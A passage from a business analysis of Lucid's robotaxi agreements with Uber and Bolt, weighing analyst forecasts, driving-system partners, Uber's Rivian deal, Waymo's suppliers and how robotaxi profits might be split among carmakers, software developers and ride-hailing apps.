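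Uber can't yet sell either block, so the loss is not final. But the shares would have to nearly quadruple from the November price for Uber to recover its money. The paper loss comes to about $11,000 per vehicle if it is treated as a development fee and spread over 35,000 vehicles. That is a substantial addition to the price of a car that should start under $50,000. Uber would probably accept it if the cars gave it a reliable alternative to Waymo. If Lucid delivered only the 10,000 Gravitys, the same loss would come to $38,600 per car.

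If Lucid asks for more money in 2027, Uber could demand a lower vehicle price or firmer delivery dates in return.

### What analysts expect

Lucid's third-quarter revenue was 11.6 percent below the roughly $396 million analysts had forecast, according to an article by the research firm StockStory on FinancialContent. The adjusted loss of $2.30 a share was also worse than the $2.21 they expected. StockStory called it a "disappointing quarter" with few positives.

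StockStory is more favourable about growth, arguing that Lucid's average revenue growth of 46 percent a year over the last two years suggests healthy demand. This argument is weak, since Lucid cut production because it had more cars than buyers, and its third-quarter revenue grew only 4 percent from a year earlier.

24/7 Wall St. makes a better case for patience. It considers PIF's larger loan more important than the missed forecasts because the loan gives Lucid time to launch Midsize. It also accepts that Lucid lowered output deliberately, which hurt short-term revenue but reduced inventory. However, it points to Lucid's negative equity and continuing use of cash, and treats the savings plan as something Lucid has yet to complete.

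Holloway's objection that the Bolt plan includes no firm order also matters for Lucid's borrowing. Uber's conditional minimum gives lenders some assurance, but they can't lend against a plan that Bolt is free to drop.

The forecasts for the coming year look optimistic. Analysts expect revenue to grow by 68.5 percent over the next 12 months. From Lucid's 2026 pace, that growth would bring annual revenue to about $2.3 billion, or 24,400 vehicles at this year's average revenue of $95,700 each. AMP-1 can build only about 15,000 a year on its single shift, and the surplus from earlier in the year would add about 2,400. Lucid would have to bring back the second shift and find buyers for the extra cars. Uber's Gravitys would account for only about 1,700 of them if delivered at an even pace, and Midsize will arrive too late to contribute much.

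Even if Lucid met these forecasts, it would still have an adjusted loss of about $2.6 billion over the next year. The analysts expect it to lose $6.67 a share across 394 million shares, down from $10.98 a share over the past year.

Lucid has promised to publish a medium-term plan with financial targets in early 2027. To judge the robotaxi orders, investors will need the plan to include the expected cost of building a Midsize car at different volumes. A revenue target would be much less useful, because Lucid could meet it by selling more cars at a loss.

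## Whether any carmaker can supply robotaxis

Lucid delivers fewer than 4,000 cars a quarter and has no Level 4 driving system of its own, yet Uber and Bolt want at least 60,000 robotaxis from it. If a carmaker this small can attract such customers, perhaps any carmaker could, though this is only an inference from the deals. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said something close to this in March 2026: "everything that moves will eventually be autonomous" (NVIDIA, 2026). He has an interest in saying so, since Nvidia sells the hardware.

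The argument runs as follows:

1. A carmaker can license a driving system from a specialist.
2. Nvidia's Hyperion gives carmakers a common set of computers and sensors.
3. Ride-hailing companies will buy from many carmakers.
4. Therefore, any company that can build a suitable car can supply robotaxis.

Even if all of this is true, it shows only that a carmaker can enter the business, not that it can make money there.

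### Driving systems for hire

Carmakers have plenty of self-driving specialists to choose from. Nuro licenses its system for robotaxis, commercial fleets and private cars, according to O'Melveny. It has already moved from converted Priuses and its own delivery vehicles to the Lucid Gravity, so it can work with more than one kind of vehicle.

Stellantis is taking this approach with three driving systems. In Luxembourg, its vehicles use Pony.ai's system and Bolt's platform (Alvarez, *Luxembourg*, 2026). InsideEVs' *Uber, Stellantis, And Wayve Want To Blanket The World In Robotaxis* describes its two plans for Uber, one with Nvidia and the other with Wayve, a British developer of driving software. Stellantis can therefore wait to see which system works best.

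But few of these systems have a long record without a driver. Nuro announced its first tests of the Gravity on public roads without a safety operator only in November 2026. Nvidia's complete driving system is not due on Uber's app until the first half of 2027. Pony.ai has more experience, but the American ban on Chinese driving software makes its system a poor choice for cars sold in the United States. Waymo has the strongest American record, and it chooses the cars for its own service.

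A carmaker can therefore easily find a partner, but it can't yet buy a system with a record like Waymo's.

### What joining Hyperion commits a carmaker to

In March 2026, Nvidia announced that the Chinese carmakers BYD and Geely and Japan's Nissan were developing Level 4 vehicles on Hyperion. Nissan will use Wayve's software. Isuzu, a Japanese truck and bus maker, is working with the software company TIER IV on a driverless bus that uses the same Nvidia computer as the Gravity robotaxi.

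Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 model should also make it easier to move software between vehicles, because it accepts different numbers of cameras and lets developers adjust the camera settings. Engineers would still have to test how each new car brakes and steers.

None of this is an order for robotaxis. Nvidia's announcement includes no vehicle numbers for the four manufacturers, and Nvidia warns readers not to take its statements as "a commitment, promise, or legal obligation". Each carmaker still has to design its own backup systems.

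BYD and Geely are a greater threat to Lucid's plan with Bolt than to its order from Uber. Both already sell cars in Europe, while American restrictions make it hard for them to sell connected cars in the United States. Nissan could compete with Lucid in both markets.

Hyperion makes entry easier for Lucid's competitors as well as for Lucid. Lucid was the only carmaker among ten companies that joined Nvidia's safety inspection lab in March. Membership may help it prepare for regulators, but other carmakers can join too.

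### Uber's agreement with Rivian

Uber's deal with Rivian, signed in March 2026, is the best evidence that ride-hailing companies will use several carmakers. The Next Web's *Uber and Rivian strike $1.25bn robotaxi deal* calls the deal's total of 50,000 vehicles "a ceiling, not a guarantee". Uber or its fleet partners would first buy 10,000 of Rivian's R2 SUVs, and from 2030 Uber could negotiate for up to 40,000 more.

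*Uber will operate its own robotaxis again* (Mathews, 2026) reports that even the first 10,000 robotaxis depend on Rivian meeting development and validation milestones. Rivian's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) confirms that Uber has committed to a minimum purchase but does not give the number.

Uber also tied much of its investment to Rivian's progress, agreeing to buy $300 million of shares at the start and up to $950 million more as Rivian reaches four further milestones, some of which require it to show that its driving system works well. On 29 October, Sriram and Roy (2026) reported in *Rivian says it's on track for $250 million Uber funding by year-end* that Rivian had not yet earned the next $250 million. Its chief executive, RJ Scaringe, was "very confident" of doing so by the end of the year but would not say what the milestone required.

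Uber's deal with Rivian also weakens the case that a robotaxi supplier only needs to build the car. Rivian is developing its own driving system, with 11 cameras, five radars, one lidar and two of its own chips, and Uber will pay a licence fee for the software. Lucid can't offer Uber the same combination of car and driving system. Fortune (2026) quotes Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, as saying that Rivian's "vertical integration" was one of the things that gave him confidence in the plan.

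Uber has invested $500 million in Lucid, which supplies the car, and reportedly committed about the same to Nuro, which supplies the driving system. It may invest $1.25 billion in Rivian, which intends to supply both. Uber receives shares for this money, so these sums are not prices for the technology, but they suggest that Uber considers the driving system at least as important as the car.

Rivian also competes with Lucid for Uber's later orders. It delivered 19,248 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026, five times as many as Lucid. Its R2 is already in production, and versions starting at $45,000 are due in 2027. Uber plans to launch Rivian robotaxis in San Francisco and Miami in 2028, around the time Lucid is due to start building its Midsize robotaxi.

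Lucid's programme is further ahead on autonomous driving. In March, Rivian still had to finish its Level 4 system and buy the robotaxi tooling, Mathews reported, while Nuro was already testing Gravitys on public roads. Rivian still loses money on each car, although its cost per vehicle fell by more than $12,000 between the second and third quarters.

### Orders, plans and cars on the road

Uber and Bolt are both working with Stellantis as well as Lucid. According to Prawitz, Stellantis announced a robotaxi strategy with Nvidia, Uber and the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn at the end of October 2025, starting with 5,000 vehicles.

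The agreements vary greatly in strength. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported in *Lucid押注自动驾驶“翻身* (2026) that Bolt and Lucid had signed only a memorandum of understanding, which companies usually use to record what they intend to do before they negotiate a binding contract.

| Carmaker and customer | Vehicles | Driving system | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar and Waymo | Most of a fleet of about 3,000 | Waymo | Carrying paying passengers |
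| Lucid and Uber | At least 35,000 | Nuro | Purchase commitment with conditions |
| Rivian and Uber | 10,000 | Rivian | Purchase commitment that depends on milestones |
| Rivian and Uber, from 2030 | Up to 40,000 more | Rivian | Option to negotiate |
| Lucid and Bolt | At least 25,000 | Nvidia | Memorandum of understanding |
| Stellantis and Uber | 5,000 at first | Nvidia | Deployment plan |
| Stellantis and Bolt | No number for Stellantis | Pony.ai in the Luxembourg test | Test and joint exploration |
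| BYD, Geely and Nissan | No number | Wayve for Nissan | Vehicles in development on Hyperion |

Uber's conditional minimums total 45,000 vehicles from two carmakers. That supports the third premise for Uber, but Bolt has so far ordered no vehicles from either of its partners.

Uber can spread its orders among several carmakers, but each of them may have to turn away other customers. Under its agreement with Uber, Rivian may not sell cars with its Level 4 system to Uber's direct competitors for a set period. Uber also gets a further head start in each new city where the two companies launch. Lucid has accepted an exclusivity clause too, but has redacted the details.

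### Waymo's suppliers

Waymo has bought cars from outside manufacturers for longer than Uber or Bolt, so its suppliers offer the best evidence of what supplying robotaxis is like. EVwire puts Waymo's active fleet at around 3,000 vehicles in 2026, most of them Jaguar I-Paces. Jaguar designed the I-Pace as an electric SUV for private buyers and Waymo added the driving system, so an established carmaker can supply a working robotaxi without developing driving software.

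But Waymo has bought far fewer cars than it once expected to. In 2018 it announced plans for up to 20,000 I-Paces and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. Eight years later, its fleet is less than 4 percent of that combined total. In the third quarter of 2026, Lucid built almost as many vehicles as Waymo has in its fleet, in a factory running far below capacity.

Those totals were upper limits, whereas Uber has promised Lucid a minimum. Even so, a carmaker that had built a factory around Waymo's plans would have lost a lot of money. Demand for robotaxis grew much more slowly than the companies had hoped, mainly because the driving system took longer to develop.

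Jaguar didn't last as Waymo's main supplier either. It has stopped making the I-Pace, and Waymo has turned to Hyundai and Geely's Zeekr brand for newer vehicles. Waymo kept the driving system, the customers and most of the operating experience when it changed cars.

### Who would keep the profit

The main objection to the claim about all carmakers is that, if true, it would be bad for them. If many of them can supply an acceptable car, Uber can ask each for a lower price. Competition would push the price towards the cost of building one more vehicle, leaving little to pay for factories and engineering.

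Suppose that a Midsize robotaxi sells for $50,000 without its driving system and costs Lucid $40,000 to build. Lucid earns $10,000 on each car, or $500 million on the 50,000 Midsize vehicles that Uber and Bolt want. If Lucid has to cut its price by 10 percent, to $45,000, to match a competitor, its profit halves to $250 million.

The other companies could be left with much more money. In spring 2026, EVwire reported that Waymo had reached 500,000 paid rides a week. Spread over 3,000 cars, that is about 24 rides per car each day. At an assumed average fare of $10, each car would bring in about $87,000 a year.

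With the costs in the earlier worked example, a Midsize car would cost about $34,000 a year to own and run. If it were as busy as Waymo's cars, it would leave about $53,000 a year for the fleet owner, the app and the developer of the driving system, or more than $300,000 over six years. Lucid's $10,000 looks small by comparison, although the $300,000 has to cover interest, taxes and software development, and fares will probably fall as more robotaxis appear.

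Who gets most of this money depends on how many driving systems work. If only one or two can operate safely in a city, their owners can charge high licence fees or run their own services, as Waymo does. If six can, the fees will fall too. Competition has already affected the price of driver assistance in private cars, a simpler product. Rivian charges $49.99 a month and Tesla $99, according to Reuters.

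In that case, the companies that control access to riders would have the advantage. About 150 million people use the Uber app, according to CleanTechnica's *Do 20,000 Lucid Robotaxis for Uber Give Lucid (and Uber) a Path*, and Lambert reported that Bolt has more than 200 million customers. A new robotaxi company would need years and a large advertising budget to attract as many. But riders can easily switch apps, so they would get some of the gain through lower fares.

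Uber's advantage carries considerable risk. It used to leave most of the cost of autonomous vehicles to its partners, but in early 2026 it began investing in vehicles to secure its supply, according to S&P Global (2026). Mathews points out that Uber will now bear the loss if the cars lose value quickly or stand idle. Lucid avoids that risk, so a modest margin is reasonable, but it needs to be positive.

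The terms of the Rivian agreement suggest that Uber already bargains hard. They include a "most favored nation" pricing provision, which normally entitles a buyer to any lower price the seller offers someone else, though this one covers a limited number of vehicles. Rivian expects to spend more on autonomy research and has dropped its forecast of an adjusted operating profit in 2027.

Uber's investments in Lucid and Rivian are good evidence that suitable cars are scarce in 2026, because it would not need to invest in carmakers if such cars were plentiful. The shortage may not last, since Rivian's robotaxi is due in 2028 and the Stellantis vehicles for Bolt in 2029. Lucid's bargaining position is therefore strongest while it is selling Gravitys, and will probably be weaker by the time it builds most of its Midsize robotaxis.

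Carmakers could also look for customers beyond the ride-hailing apps. Fortune (2025) reported that Volkswagen had signed a letter of intent with BVG, Berlin's public transport operator, which carries three million people a day. A robotaxi service under BVG's name could attract riders faster than a new Volkswagen service would. Lucid could sell to transport operators too, but it would still need a partner to provide the driving system.

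### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla and Zoox make both the car and the driving system, so they can design the two together and keep the profit that Lucid, Nuro and Uber would have to share. But they have to pay for everything themselves, and if their driving system fails, they can't easily replace it with another company's.

Tesla could be a strong competitor if it meets its targets. It aims for the Cybercab to cost less than $30,000 and run for as little as 20 cents a mile, according to Teslarati. If that price includes the driving system and the other costs match the Midsize example, a paid mile would cost about 81 cents, compared with $1.13 for the Lucid. Most of the difference comes from the assumed $40,000 price of the Lucid's separate driving system.

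The 20-cent target is less believable. The car would cost 9 cents a mile and electricity nearly 5, leaving about 6 of the 20 cents for servicing, insurance and remote support, compared with 35 cents in the worked example. Tesla may have left out some of these costs or assumed that they fall sharply in a large fleet.

Building its own cars can be slow for a newcomer like Zoox. In 2025 its factory in Hayward, California, was making one robotaxi a day, according to Value the Markets' *Amazon hopes to deliver 10,000 robotaxis annually with new factory, challenging Waymo*. Zoox hoped to reach three an hour in 2026 and 10,000 a year by 2027. Lucid's factory can already build more than 10,000 cars a year, which gives it an advantage over a robotaxi company that has to learn manufacturing from scratch.

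Both approaches can succeed, but passengers who choose Tesla or Zoox robotaxis reduce the number of cars that fleet owners need from outside suppliers. Mathews reported that Uber has tried to work with Tesla without success. If Tesla can run a large, safe service near its target price, Uber will put more pressure on Lucid and Rivian to cut their prices.

### What Lucid has shown so far

Lucid's supporters can answer the objection about margins by arguing that autonomy-ready cars are hard to build, that Lucid's efficiency makes its cars cheaper to run, and that an early supplier learns before its competitors do.

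The evidence is strongest for Lucid's engineering. Lucid has supplied more than 100 Gravitys, and Nuro now tests them without a safety operator. A carmaker starting today would need time to design the backup systems and test them with a partner's software. Fitting the driving system on the assembly line could also make Lucid's robotaxis cheaper and more consistent than Waymo's, since Waymo adds its equipment after the carmaker has built the car. Lucid has not yet built robotaxis this way in volume.

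Waymo's experience with Jaguar shows that Lucid's engineering is not unique. Large carmakers have more engineers and money than Lucid and can do similar work once they see enough demand. Lucid's lead will therefore probably last only a few years.

Lucid's Air has long ranked among the most efficient cars in official American tests, but the company has not yet proved Midsize's efficiency. Even if Midsize meets Lucid's projection, the savings on electricity would be modest. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a car that gets 4.35 miles per kilowatt-hour instead of 3.5 saves about $3,350 over 300,000 miles. A competitor with the less efficient car could offset that advantage by cutting its price by about $3,700.

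The comparison with Rivian is even closer. If Uber paid $45,000 for an R2 and $50,000 for a Lucid Midsize, Lucid's projected efficiency would make up the $5,000 difference only if the R2 got less than about 3.3 miles per kilowatt-hour.

The evidence that being early will give a company a lasting advantage is weakest for Lucid. Lucid should learn which parts wear out and how to fit sensors quickly, and it may get better at working with different software once the Bolt programme begins. But Nuro learns the most about driving, Uber about passengers, and Oro Mobility about cleaning and repairs. Lucid will benefit from their experience only if they share it.

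If paid rides begin in early 2027, Lucid will have nearly two years of results from the Gravity before it starts building Midsize robotaxis for Uber in late 2028. It could use those results to correct faults that Rivian and Stellantis have not yet encountered. Any further delay to the Gravity service would shorten that lead.
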